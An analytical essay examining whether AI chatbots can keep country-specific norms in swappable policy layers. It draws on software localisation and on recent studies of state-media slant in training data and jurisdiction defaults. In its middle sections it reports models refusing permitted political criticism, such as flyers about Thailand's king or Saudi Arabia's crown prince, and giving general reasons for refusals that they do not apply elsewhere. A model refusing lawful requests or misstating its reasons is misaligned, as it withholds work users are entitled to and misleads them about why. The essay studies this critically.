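# Should country-specific norms be kept apart from a base AI model? The software localisation rule applied to learned weights

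## The software rule and the argument built on it

Internationalisation means designing software once so that people can adapt it to any country or language without changing its code. Localisation means adapting that software to a particular country or language. Programmers abbreviate the two words to i18n and l10n, where the number is how many letters are left out. W3C's *Localization vs. Internationalization*, an explainer from the consortium that maintains the web's technical standards, describes a division of labour in which designers and developers internationalise a product, and translators and localisers then adapt it for each market.

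Engineers conclude from this that whatever is specific to one country or language should be stored in separate files, outside the program. Instantiations' *Overview of internationalization* (2015), part of the software firm's documentation, gives the strict ideal that no code should depend on the user's language, the characters that language needs, or the formats the user expects for times, dates and money. Messages, menus, prompts, help texts and icons all belong outside the code. The rule saves money because a firm that follows it can enter a new country by paying translators, without first having to rewrite the program.

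AI developers face a similar question. A chatbot can have users in a hundred countries with different laws, customs and limits on speech. One proposal is to build it the way engineers build a word processor, with the same trained model, called the base model, in every country and a replaceable policy layer on top for each jurisdiction's norms. A base model consists of weights, the numbers learned in training that together determine its behaviour. Whether the software rule supports the proposal depends on how far learned weights resemble program code, so it helps to know how the rule works in software.

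### How a program finds its local text

In a program that hasn't been internationalised, display text such as "Keyboard shortcuts" is written into the code everywhere the program shows it. NLnet's *Best practices for localization and internationalization*, a guide for free-software projects, tells developers to replace each such phrase with a call to a function that looks up the text. The function needs a locale, an identifier that usually combines a language and a region, such as de_CH for German in Switzerland or en_US for English in the United States. The text moves into a resource file, which is kept outside the program code and holds the text and formats for one locale.

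When the program runs, it reads the locale from the operating system, the web browser's request or a user setting, then loads the matching file and fills the empty slots from it. Once a program works this way, NLnet notes, supporting another language may take no more than adding a file. But the code becomes harder to follow. *Service-Oriented Re-engineering of Legacy JEE Applications* (2019) uses this procedure to illustrate how hard modern programs are to analyse, since an engineer must trace through several layers to find out what a program prints.

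Resource files are rarely complete, and engineers prefer them that way. Most of what holds for German in Switzerland also holds for German in Austria, and copying it into both files would double the work of every correction. Unicode, the consortium that maintains the common encoding for characters in every script, also publishes a large database of locale data that Windows, macOS and many other systems use. The data is arranged as a tree, with a general locale called root at the top, languages below it, and regions below those. Each language or region stores only its differences from its parent. When an entry is missing, the software looks in the next more general locale, going from en_US to en and then to root. This rule is called fallback.

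### A Swiss price and a Swiss date

Suppose a shop's program has to show a price of 1234.50 francs and the date 5 December 2026 to a customer whose locale is de_CH. (This is standard German as the Swiss write it. Unicode keeps a separate file, under the code gsw, for the Swiss German dialects.)

The program finds a price format in the Swiss file, so it looks no further. Unicode's 2018 version of that file puts the currency first, a point before the decimals and a raised mark between the thousands, which gives CHF 1’234.50. For dates, the Swiss file contains some weekday abbreviations but no month names and no pattern for a full date, so the program turns to the German file. LocalePlanet's *ICU Locale “German” (de)* shows that this file has the pattern day, month name, year, and the month name Dezember, so the customer sees 5. Dezember 2026. If the German file had also lacked a pattern, the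 program would have used root, where Unicode puts the year first and numbers the months.

| Locale | Price under this locale's format | Date under this locale's format |
|---|---|---|
| de_CH (German in Switzerland) | CHF 1’234.50 | no entry, so the search moves to de |
| de (German) | 1.234,50 CHF | 5. Dezember 2026 |
| root | CHF 1,234.50 | 2026 M12 5 |

The customer's screen therefore mixes two levels, with Swiss numbers beside a German date, and LocalePlanet's *ICU Locale “Swiss High German” (de_CH)* lists that mixture as the finished result. Inheritance avoids a lot of duplication. Unicode's *Locale Data Summary for de_CH*, a chart from 2013, has just 22 entries in which Switzerland differs from its parent locale, and some of those record only the Swiss use of ss for ß.

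The way this arrangement treats gaps matters more for norms than for dates. Unicode presumes that data a locale inherits from its parent is as valid as data in the locale's own file. Contributors can mark an inherited entry as checked when they submit data, but the published files do not need the mark, and software behaves the same without it. A special value marks entries that a locale deliberately leaves empty. For example, a language may have no phrase for "two days ago", and the value stops the software from borrowing one from the parent. Inheriting a date pattern unchecked does little harm, but if the missing entry were a rule about medical advice, the parent's rule would apply in a country where perhaps nobody had ever looked at it.

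The root file raises a different difficulty. The search has to end in some default, and even in a file of formats that default is slightly English. Unicode aims to keep root's contents neutral between languages and territories wherever possible, and M12 for December is an admirable attempt. But root also abbreviates the days of the week as Sun, Mon and Tue, and one of its date patterns contains the English words "week" and "of".

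Some settings depend on language and others on region. If a program requests French for the United States and no such file exists, Unicode's rules take the price layout from French but make the default currency the US dollar, because currency depends on region. For settings such as the first day of the week or the measurement system, the standard's search order drops the language first and keeps the region. Law also depends on place. A French speaker in Texas is subject to Texas law, so a system that inferred the applicable rules from the language of the conversation would choose the wrong ones.

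Choosing a fallback requires judgement. The simple method removes parts of the identifier one at a time from the end, and it often gives a poor result. Microsoft's *Locale fallback* gives the example of Mexican Spanish, which truncation reduces to generic Spanish, presumably that of Spain, although Latin American Spanish would be closer. Unicode's maintainers have therefore written exceptions into the tree by hand. When no related language is available, some systems use the computer's default language, so an Arabic speaker may receive English or French without knowing either. Microsoft concedes that no fallback system is perfect and that software cannot reliably determine which substitute would suit a given user.

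### The evidence on cost

The best-known warning against mixing a program's text with its code is the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3. In the early 1980s Lotus took two years to separate the two, and it lost the market lead in Europe to Microsoft's Multiplan. The time the separation took is more informative than the lost lead, because the delay may not have been the only cause of the loss.

A better documented case comes from State Street, an American financial company. In *Software Internationalization and Localization*, Xia, Lo, Zhu and colleagues (2013) describe how they reworked one of its older systems, which had 30 modules and more than five million lines of code. They first ranked the source code to find the parts worth studying, then used those parts to derive the typical patterns that needed to change. Some patterns were safe to convert automatically, but for others a developer had to check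 the surrounding code before deciding whether to convert them. A search tool then located every match, and the team moved the hard-coded text into resource files for translation.

They modified 504,000 lines, about a tenth of the system. Software made 79.76% of those changes, which left roughly 100,000 lines for people. The error rate that Xia and colleagues report for acceptance testing and deployment implies about 110 bugs in all. The case supports the rule because late separation was a big job, but it also weakens it somewhat, because a team with good tools finished the job and the result worked. The tools could make most of the changes because a hard-coded phrase sits on a particular line of a particular file, where a search can find it. Anyone who argues for layers in AI has to ask what the equivalent search would be in learned weights.

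Other accounts agree that internationalising software late is harder, but give less detail about how much harder. *Building a system for front end translations*, by engineers at the website builder Squarespace, describes facing a ten-year-old codebase of more than 480,000 lines in 7,000 files that colleagues were changing every day. Tableau, which makes data-analysis software, calls translating text embedded in code very difficult and expensive. W3C compares late internationalisation with the repairs before the year 2000, when programmers had to fix two-digit years written on the assumption that every year began with 19.

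Many of the stronger cost claims come from firms that sell localisation tools or services, so they should be given less weight. Codemod, which sells automated code changes, reports that its customer Padoa, a French maker of occupational-health software, had planned to put seven developers on the job for nine months. That is 63 months of labour, but it is an estimate for a plan that Padoa dropped, and Codemod sold Padoa the alternative. The evidence as a whole also lacks a control, because firms do not build the same product twice, once with its text separate and once with it mixed in, and compare the costs. The claim that early separation is cheaper is well supported for text in code, but the size of the saving is unknown.

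### Where the rule strains in ordinary software

Software has never quite divided into a neutral program and a file of local text. Plurals are the standard example. English has one form for a single file and another for every other number, including zero, whereas French, in Unicode's rules, groups zero with one. Polish has more categories than English. A resource file can store a text for each category, but code must first calculate which category a number falls into. A program that sorts words by the numeric codes of their characters puts ä after z, while German readers, as NLnet points out, look for it next to a. Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, so the page layout has to support them. OpenOffice.org, a free office suite, handled differences of this kind with switches that programmers set when they compile the code, which made the local differences part of the program again.

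Programmers who expect these problems can plan for them using known solutions. The programming language C is a more instructive example of failure, because its local content was properly separated and still caused bugs. C has a function called setlocale that switches a whole program to the conventions of one locale. In French mode, the program writes 1.5 as 1,5, which is right on a screen but wrong in a data file that other programs will read. Baron (2012), who worked on the code of the web browser Firefox, explains the problem in *Beware of locale-specific behavior in the C library*. The function affects every part of the program at once, including the parts that write files and communicate with other computers. This caused a "constant stream of bugs" in code that worked for its American author but failed abroad. A search of Firefox's code found hundreds of places where the same thing could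 happen.

Other software had similar problems. An entry in Red Hat Bugzilla, a Linux company's bug tracker, shows a short program printing 42.000000 under the default locale and 42,000000 under the German one. It also mentions a documentation tool whose output broke when it began producing measurements such as 1,6666cm. A report on the mailing list of musl, a C library, described a program whose data files became invalid on any computer with a non-English locale that uses a decimal comma. Felker (2019), in *Re: printf doesn't respect locale*, replied that the application's author may not be at fault, since other libraries sometimes call setlocale without the author's knowledge.

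Firefox's developers mostly avoided the affected functions and used replacements that ignore the locale. Baron also proposed running some of the automatic tests in French and others in Japanese, because developers don't notice the problem in the United States, where the local convention looks the same as the universal one. In these cases, people wanted the locale setting to put a comma in a number on the screen, but it also changed how Firefox communicated with servers, which nobody intended.

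There is also disagreement about how much of a program counts as local. Santini (2018) argues in *Semiotic internationalization and localization of computer programs* that icons, buttons, layout and the guiding metaphors of an interface are cultural symbols too, typically those of American programmers or Western office workers. On this view, translators should be free to change all of them, which would leave much less in the supposedly neutral core. W3C partly supports this view by accepting that localisation may require rethinking a product's logic, for instance where accounting works differently.

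Lommel's *When internationalization isn't enough* retells a June 2019 Politico report about a system that Epic, a large American maker of health-record software, supplied to Danish hospitals. Many functions dealt with billing patients, which Denmark's publicly funded health service does not need. The roles of doctors and nurses followed American legal requirements, and the software stopped Danish staff from doing parts of their jobs. One physician thought American medical culture was so deeply built into the design that nobody could separate the two. After three years and more than $500 million of public money, the software still did not fully work.

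Lommel believes that Epic had probably internationalised its code correctly. The text was in its proper place, but the American assumptions were in the functions, which resource files do not control. He would therefore extend the separation to functions. Where these differ between countries, he says developers should write separate modules, such as a German tax module, and make each one translatable, since an expatriate in Germany may want to read German tax rules in English. Lommel is an analyst at a research firm that serves the language industry, and he gives no figures for his claim that planning early saves money, but his diagnosis of the Danish case does not depend on that claim. He also warns that machine-learning developers who lack local training data may translate American data instead, and bring in American ways of doing things with it.

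### Where an AI system can store a norm

An ordinary program keeps local content either in its code or in a separate file. An AI system has more places to put it, and the content is easier to change in some than in others. Norway, for example, bans alcohol advertising, so a company might decide that its chatbot should not recommend particular beer brands to users there.

The company could add or remove material about beer in the training data, the text from which the model learns, but this would have no effect until the company trained the model again. It could also leave the original training alone and change the weights by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Here, the examples would be conversations in which the assistant declines to name a brand. Either way, the norm ends up in the same numbers that hold the model's grammar and arithmetic,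 and there is no line of text that an engineer could edit.

An adapter keeps the addition separate from the base model. It is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model, and an operator can attach it for Norway and detach it elsewhere. The remaining options leave all weights unchanged. A system prompt is a set of written instructions that the operator places before the user's message, and it could state the rule about brands in one sentence. With retrieval, the system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question, perhaps the Norwegian alcohol law, and gives them to the model along with the question. A guard model is a separate classifier that checks the main model's inputs or outputs against a policy, and it could block any answer that praised a brand.

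An adapter, a system prompt, a store of retrieved rules and a guard model can each serve as a policy layer, because an operator can replace them without retraining the base model. In that respect they resemble resource files, but they determine the output less directly. A program copies the text of a resource file to the screen, so a translator who writes Dezember knows that the customer will read Dezember. A model computes its answer from its weights and all its inputs, and a written instruction is just one of those inputs, so the sentence about beer brands only makes a certain answer more likely.

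### Four kinds of local matter

"Local norms" is a loose term, and the software rule fits some of the things it covers much better than others. Beer is again a useful example.

The first category is language and format, such as the word for beer, the choice between pints and half-litres, and the use of a comma or point in the price. Engineers designed resource files for these details. They usually have an agreed answer that few people object to, and mistakes are easy to see.

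Facts about local law are different. Shops in Germany may sell beer to customers of 16, while the minimum age in the United States is 21. Such statements are true or false regardless of where someone asks, though a legislature can change the law overnight. A traveller in Chicago may want to know the German rule, so a base model has good reason to contain the laws of every country, provided the system can identify which one applies. *FinReporting* (2026) presents an AI system for reading company accounts from several jurisdictions, a narrow field in which this difference arises. Its workflow extracts the figures and maps them to a common scheme, since localisation here "extends beyond translation or format conversion".

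Custom covers questions like whether a dinner guest should bring a bottle, or whether to offer one to a colleague who may not drink. No statute settles them, and people within one country answer them differently depending on their region, religion and age. Whoever writes a country's file would have to choose whose custom to record.

Some country-specific norms are legal limits on what may be said. The Norwegian advertising ban is a mild example. Software companies faced a harder one with maps. A bill proposed in India in 2016 would have made it a crime to show Kashmir's borders differently from how the government shows them, and Pakistan draws those borders differently. Such limits govern what a company may tell users in a certain place, sometimes about a question of fact, rather than correct a mistake in the program. Two countries' demands can also conflict, so that no single answer satisfies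 both.

### The six premises

For the software rule to justify a common base model with a separate layer of norms for each jurisdiction, six things must hold.

1. Neutral core: the base model is free of local content.
2. Selection: the system can tell which jurisdiction's norms apply to a given conversation.
3. Clean replacement: changing one jurisdiction's layer leaves the rest of the system's behaviour as it was.
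4. Coverage: everything that ought to differ between jurisdictions fits inside the layer.
5. Cost: separating local norms early is cheaper than correcting a mixed system later.
6. Permission: what the layers allow to vary between countries is something that may rightly vary.

The damage from a failure depends on where it occurs. If the core is not neutral, each layer has to suppress another country's habits as well as supply its own, and a country without a layer gets those habits unchanged. If the system selects the wrong layer, a user in Zurich gets Vienna's rules, though better information about the user might fix this. If layers cannot be replaced cleanly, the company would have to test every country's version after an edit meant for one, and would lose much of the saving in upkeep. If coverage is incomplete, as in the Danish hospital's case, the layer works but the problem lies elsewhere.

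The premises may hold for some kinds of local material and not for others. A layer might carry formats and tax thresholds very well but social customs badly. Whether a layer is permissible is hardly an issue for a decimal comma, since nobody has a moral objection to one. It becomes the main question when one country's layer withholds information that people elsewhere can get by asking. In that case, a layer that works perfectly may be worse than one that sometimes lets the information through.

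## Local norms that are already in the common model

Even software's common core is not quite neutral, since Unicode's root locale contains some English. But people typed that English into a file and can take it out, whereas norms can enter a model's weights without anyone putting them there.

Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it copied from the web. In post-training, they use sample conversations and ratings of the model's answers to turn it into an assistant. Because pretraining rewards accurate prediction, a claim that appears on a million pages shapes the weights far more than one that appears on ten, whether or not it is true.

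Countries supply this text unevenly. English dominates, and within any language the freely available text depends partly on who can afford to give it away. Many independent newspapers charge their readers, and the New York Times is suing AI companies for using its articles without payment. State-owned outlets often charge nothing, and a government that also censors its critics increases its share of the text that remains.

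### Chinese state media in the training text

Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this process through six studies in *State media control influences large language models*, which Nature published in May 2026. They first searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models that contains about 190 million documents in Chinese. They looked for documents that shared long runs of words with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government, or with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping.

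More than 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64%, were matches. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share was between 3.28% and 23.98%, depending on the keyword, while among documents about football and the weather it was near the average. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site, so a company that blocked those sites would still have collected most of the matching documents.

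A news item from Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026) says that state-scripted news is 41 times as common in this text as Chinese Wikipedia. That figure compares copies of state media anywhere on the web with pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copies of Wikipedia articles in the same way, the ratio was 12, which is still large.

Companies rarely publish what they train on, so the second study tested whether commercial models had seen such text. The researchers took 1,000 phrases typical of state media, each 20 words long, and gave the first half of each to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. These results suggest that the companies had not removed all state media from their training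 data.

### What the added text does to the answers

Only the third of the six studies changes a model's training text and measures the result. The researchers used Llama 2 13B, whose weights Meta has published and whose original training text contained very little Chinese. They further trained one copy on government-scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news, and a third on other Chinese web text. All three copies then received the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama that had received only the post-training.

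When the model had been trained on 6,400 scripted articles, GPT-4o rated its new answer as more favourable to the Chinese government in almost 80% of comparisons. The other two collections moved the answers in the same direction, but less. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and a copy trained on 64,000 ordinary web documents both answered that it is, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. The effect also spread to other languages, strongly to Japanese, which shares characters with Chinese, and to some extent to English.

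Because the copies differed only in their added text, this is causal evidence that such text can shift a model's answers, but it doesn't measure the size of the shift in ChatGPT or Claude. Text that comes late in training tends to affect a model more than earlier text, and here the state media came last in pretraining. To save computing, the researchers also trained an adapter using LoRA, a common method, instead of changing all of Llama's weights.

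### The same question in two languages

Outsiders cannot vary a commercial model's training text, so the researchers varied the language of the question. They expected any influence from Chinese state media to be strongest in Chinese. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, asked once in Chinese and once in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

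Evaluations by judge models showed the same tendency in four models, ranging from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The fifth study found it again with questions that real users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question sites. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives a simple example. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on how one defines democracy.

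These comparisons show that the language of the question changes the answer, but not why. People who have never seen a government script may also write more warmly about China in Chinese than others do in English, and the Llama trained on ordinary Chinese web text did become somewhat more favourable.

The sixth study is correlational. It covers 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language, so local media probably supplied much of the text in that language. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language favoured those in power, compared with the answers in English. Where the press was freest, there was little difference, or a slight one in the opposite direction. The researchers did not find the pattern when they asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so it is unlikely that some languages simply produce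 more favourable answers. But countries without a free press differ from the rest in many other ways. Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, and they base their conclusion on all six together.

Politics is probably not the only subject affected. A smaller study of 41 vaccination schedules from around the world found signs that public health agencies influence models in much the same way. Having a national vaccination schedule in a model is useful, but the schedule is still a local norm that nobody chose to put in the common weights.

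The audits of commercial models took place between November 2023 and February 2025, and the companies have since replaced those models. The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, so the researchers repeated the work on models that were current when it came out, as they explain in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. *Model Audit*, a page on the resulting website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English about Chinese leaders and institutions. *Cross-National Audit* again found the link with press freedom.

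The old and new figures are not strictly comparable. The website leaves out questions that a model refused to answer, whereas the paper included them. *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer models complete more of the state media phrases, but the researchers told only the newer models to continue the text without comment, which may explain some of the increase.

### Ten models and a protest flyer

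*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) tested whether AI models would write criticism of governments, which is closer to a matter of law than the tone in which they describe a government. The report is by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. In March, researchers sent requests in English to ten commercial models from an internet address in Australia. One request announced a protest in a particular country and asked for a flyer criticising a leader or institution there. Another asked for a satirical limerick. The targets in each country were an office such as the presidency, a named person, an institution or ruling party, and the government in general. The researchers made each request five times and switched off the extra content filters that cloud providers offer.

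*Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) compares how often AI models refused requests for flyers and poems about ten jurisdictions. The five restrictive ones, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The five permissive ones, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, have no such laws or hardly ever enforce them. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The rate for China was 45%. In a statistical model that allows for differences between AI models, jurisdictions and targets, the odds of refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive jurisdictions. This estimate is rough because the sample has so few countries, and its confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1.

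The averages conceal large differences between models, as the rates for eight of the ten show.

| Model | Refusals, permissive jurisdictions | Refusals, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

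Some refusals cited the law of the country whose leader or government the flyer criticised. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the king of Thailand because it could not produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which make it a crime to insult the monarch. DeepSeek-V3 refused a flyer about the Saudi government partly because it might break Saudi laws on public discourse and assembly. One of Llama 4 Maverick's refusals to criticise Xi Jinping mentioned that such material could be illegal in China. All these flyers are legal in Australia, where the requests came from.

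In other refusals, the models cited general rules that they did not follow elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five flyers about the Saudi crown prince, sometimes saying that it makes no such material about any political leader, but it produced all five about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles III. The Oversight Board warns that a model's account of its own reasons is unreliable, so even a refusal that cites Thai law does not prove that Thai law caused it.

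The flyer request also has a weakness. It places the protest in the country concerned, so a model trained to avoid endangering people might refuse because somebody could be arrested for handing out the flyer in Bangkok. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits that explanation. Neither explanation easily accounts for Taiwan, which had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten even though it has no enforced law of this kind and protesters there run little risk. Perhaps the models had learned to treat anything connected with China as sensitive.

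The Board says it cannot determine the cause. It lists several possible causes: biases in the training text, the effects of post-training, deliberate restrictions, and combinations of these. Suzor, who sits on the Board, writes in *An Export We Don’t Want* that many of the effects could come from inadequate checking by companies and not from censorship. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, a news article on the Board's test and the work on state media, that neither shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models.

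### Which stage of training is responsible

If the slant comes mainly from post-training, a company has more control over it, because post-training uses far less material and the company selects that material. The best evidence that post-training is the main source comes from *It's the Humans, Not the Data* by Bladon and Bent (2026). They compared seven small models, each from a different company, before and after post-training. They gave the models descriptions of incidents between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably.

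Six of the seven pretrained models were close to neutral. After post-training, six of the seven families had moved in the direction one would guess from the developer's home country. Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, changed the most, with its odds of siding with China rising from about even to roughly 18 to 1. With only seven companies, six moving as expected could be chance, but the change in Qwen is too large to be explained by chance.

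This result is probably compatible with the finding that state media influence models through pretraining, though the two seem to conflict. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a pretrained model may hold a bias that their multiple-choice questions do not bring out. Their figures also show a slight bias, since all seven pretrained models favoured China a little more when the question was in Chinese. Pretraining may supply several countries' ways of talking about a subject, and post-training may then make one of them the usual answer.

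Whether pretraining or later training contributes more local norms matters little for the neutral-core premise. A model fresh from pretraining only continues text, so any common model that a company could offer users as an assistant has been through both stages. The people who write the sample conversations and rate the answers in the later stage also bring local norms.

### Defaults that nobody has listed

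Anyone can open Unicode's root file, find an English default and see which locales inherit it. A model also has defaults, which it follows when no instruction covers the case, but no file lists them. People discover these defaults by asking the model questions, so they find only the ones they think to ask about. The Oversight Board collected 13,524 responses, which cover seven requests, ten jurisdictions and one language. The results apply only to the versions the Board tested, so the tests have to be repeated after each release.

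Every testing method misses something, and comparing a model's answers in two languages cannot detect a slant that is the same in both. In *Model Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro has a fairly small gap between its Chinese and English answers only because its English answers already describe China's political system in the government's own terms.

Counting refusals misses what a model says when it answers. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reviews 128 answers in Chinese from four models to questions that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. All four models detected the sensitive content internally, but each handled it quite differently. GLM refused 12% of the questions and answered the other 88% accurately, with no propaganda. It would still score worse on a refusal count than a model that answered every question with propaganda.

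Overall totals can also mislead. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) could not show from total refusals that Chinese models treat politics differently from American ones. The study then varied only whether a request concerned China, a foreign country or an invented place. The Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when it concerned China. A tester needs to suspect a particular default quite strongly before designing a comparison like that.

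Developers may find it hardest to suspect the defaults of their own country, as Firefox's programmers did. An American company can check its model for slant about Thailand by asking questions in Thai. But Waight and colleagues measure slant as a difference from the English answer, and nobody has shown that the English answer is neutral.

### Whether layers need a neutral core

A defender of layers can take all this as support. Thai law already affects what a person in Brisbane can get from some models, though nobody announced this and it is hard to switch off. If the restriction were in a Thai policy layer, people would know where to find it, its reach would be limited, and critics could read it. The Board's figures also suggest that a common model can do without this default. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no flyers or limericks, and GPT-5.2 refused at almost the same rate for both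 groups of countries.

Critics can reply that a layer only adds to what is underneath. A Swiss locale file can be short because its writer can look up everything it will inherit, but someone writing a Thai layer cannot look up what the model does by default. Moving the lèse-majesté rule into that layer would also not remove it from the weights. Waight and colleagues note that it is hard to remove the influence of particular training text from a finished model without making the model worse. They add that a company could hide the difference between languages, for instance by translating every question behind the scenes, without removing the influence.

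The critics are right about the premise, because no tested model is free of local content. Defenders can still hope for a core that a company has tested and corrected on the subjects its layers deal with. That is a reasonable engineering goal, and the differences between models suggest that companies can make progress towards it. But in software, programmers remove local content from the core once and translators fill the files. Here the company would have to keep looking for norms it did not know it had included, in every language and about every country it serves.

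A model that passes one such test may fail another. Grok 4 Fast refused no requests for flyers or limericks, and it answered nearly every question about whether a government deserved support, was doing a good job or gave people good reasons to protest. Its answers were favourable to Taiwan's authorities 49% of the time and to Chile's 2%. Both places are free democracies, and the Oversight Board could not explain the difference.

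## Working out which jurisdiction's rules apply

Even with a well-tested common model and a good policy layer for every country, a company would have to attach the right layer to each conversation. Ordinary software rarely has trouble with this, because the user or the device declares a locale and a wrong guess is usually obvious. Someone in Lisbon who opens a program and finds Polish menus knows to change the language setting. But a person who asks a chatbot about unemployment benefit and receives another country's rules sees a fluent answer with no obvious sign of the mistake.

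*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) cites a business magazine's report that accountants spent part of the 2026 tax season correcting AI advice that applied US tax rules to Canadian taxpayers. Canadians who write in English give a model few clues that they are not American, apart from occasional differences in spelling.

### The available signals

An AI service can look at the language of the message, the IP address, the country on the user's account, any location the user mentions and the place the question is about. Language shows what a person can read. An IP address shows roughly where the connection comes from. The account country may be where the user lived several years ago. A location the user states is probably the best evidence of where they are, but many messages don't contain one. The place a question is about may have no connection with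 the user, since someone in Oslo can ask about Thai beer laws without ever going to Thailand.

These signals probably agree for most people. They conflict for migrants, travellers and people who cross a border to work, many of whom need legal information more than others do because they don't know the local institutions.

Lawyers divide a related problem into two questions. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) separates the question of which court has authority to hear a dispute from the question of which country's law governs it. The European Union has a separate regulation for each, and a French court may have to apply German law. A chatbot needs a similar distinction between the law its answer describes and the law that limits what the answer may contain.

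*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that legal reasoning first identifies which rules govern a situation, then considers how to comply with them. In a layered system, the common model or a separate classifier therefore has to understand the question before any country's layer is in place, so it needs to know a fair amount of law itself.

### What models assume when nobody names a country

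Wang and Suresh tested which country's rules a model applies when the user doesn't name one. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and removed every country name, statute, agency and local term. A bilingual researcher prepared matching versions in English and Mandarin Chinese. They tested four models from American developers (Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash) and three from Chinese developers (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-Chat).

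Each model received every prompt in both languages under three conditions: with no system prompt, with a system prompt telling it to be a helpful assistant and answer directly and concisely, and with one telling it to give only its single best response. This produced 2,520 answers. An annotator labelled each answer by the country whose rules it mainly used, without knowing which model had written it. Answers that compared several countries and answers that stayed general had separate labels. A second person relabelled 150 answers and agreed with the original label in 83.3% of cases.

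| System prompt | English question, US rules: American models | English question, US rules: Chinese models | Chinese question, China's rules: American models | Chinese question, China's rules: Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 29.2% | 16.1% | 42.9% | 61.7% |
| Helpful assistant | 30.0% | 18.9% | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| One answer only | 69.6% | 81.1% | 58.8% | 46.1% |

Across all seven models, 74.5% of answers to English questions used US rules and 53.3% of answers to Chinese questions used China's. Both figures come from the condition in which models had to give a single answer, so they overstate how often a model settles on one country's rules in normal use, at least in English. In the other two conditions, only about a quarter of the English answers used US rules. Most of the rest compared several countries or kept to general principles.

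The instruction made much less difference in Chinese, where about half of the answers used China's rules in every condition. The language of the question mattered more than the developer's home country. American models applied US rules to at most 1.2% of the questions asked in Chinese, and in every condition all seven models leaned towards China's rules when asked in Chinese and US rules when asked in English.

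Assuming that a user who writes in Chinese lives in China fails for a Chinese-speaking nurse in Toronto who asks about overtime, and she may not know enough about Canadian employment law to notice the error. A company might defend the assumption as sensible because most people who write in Chinese do live in China, but Wang and Suresh worry most about users like the nurse, who have to detect and correct the error themselves.

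Their study does not establish why the models behave this way. The two sets of prompts differ in wording as well as language, and commercial providers may add hidden instructions or adjust answers to the user's presumed location. The prompts were also bare phrases with no follow-up, whereas real users give more context and a model can ask them for what is missing. The researchers did not measure whether people believed the wrong answers or acted on them.

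For *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected 3,077 questions that people had asked chatbots. Some name a place, such as one about calculating value-added tax on a shopping list in the Philippines, but others don't, such as one asking when the first child labour law passed. In their tests of three widely used models, a default American perspective was among the four most frequent failures, and web search did not consistently improve the answers. The researchers filtered out questions in other languages, so they could not compare languages as Wang and Suresh did. Their results still make it less likely that artificially short prompts alone explain the American default.

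Wang and Suresh advise developers not to choose a country's rules based on language alone. If the user has named a place, the model should follow the rules there. If not, and the answer depends on the place, the model should ask, or briefly warn that the rules differ. A model that has to answer first should briefly compare a few countries, or say at the start which country it is assuming. They admit that frequent questions would annoy people and that long comparisons are hard to read, and they have not tested whether any of these measures helps users. Still, asking "Which country do you live in?" takes much less work than building a better guessing system.

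### A Turkish speaker in Germany asks about Thailand

Suppose a woman from Izmir now lives in Cologne. She asks an American company's chatbot, in Turkish, what speakers at a protest in Bangkok said about the Thai king. She opened her account before she left Turkey.

The company has a policy layer for each country. For the sake of the example, the Turkish layer restricts criticism of Turkish officials, the Thai layer restricts criticism of the Thai monarchy, and the German and American layers restrict neither. (Actual speech law in these countries is more complicated.)

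| Signal | Rules it would load | What she would see |
|---|---|---|
| Language: Turkish | Turkey | The speeches, though the chatbot might refuse a follow-up comparing the king with Turkey's president |
| Network address: Cologne | Germany | The speeches |
| Network address: her employer's American network | United States | The speeches, but without any limits that German law does require |
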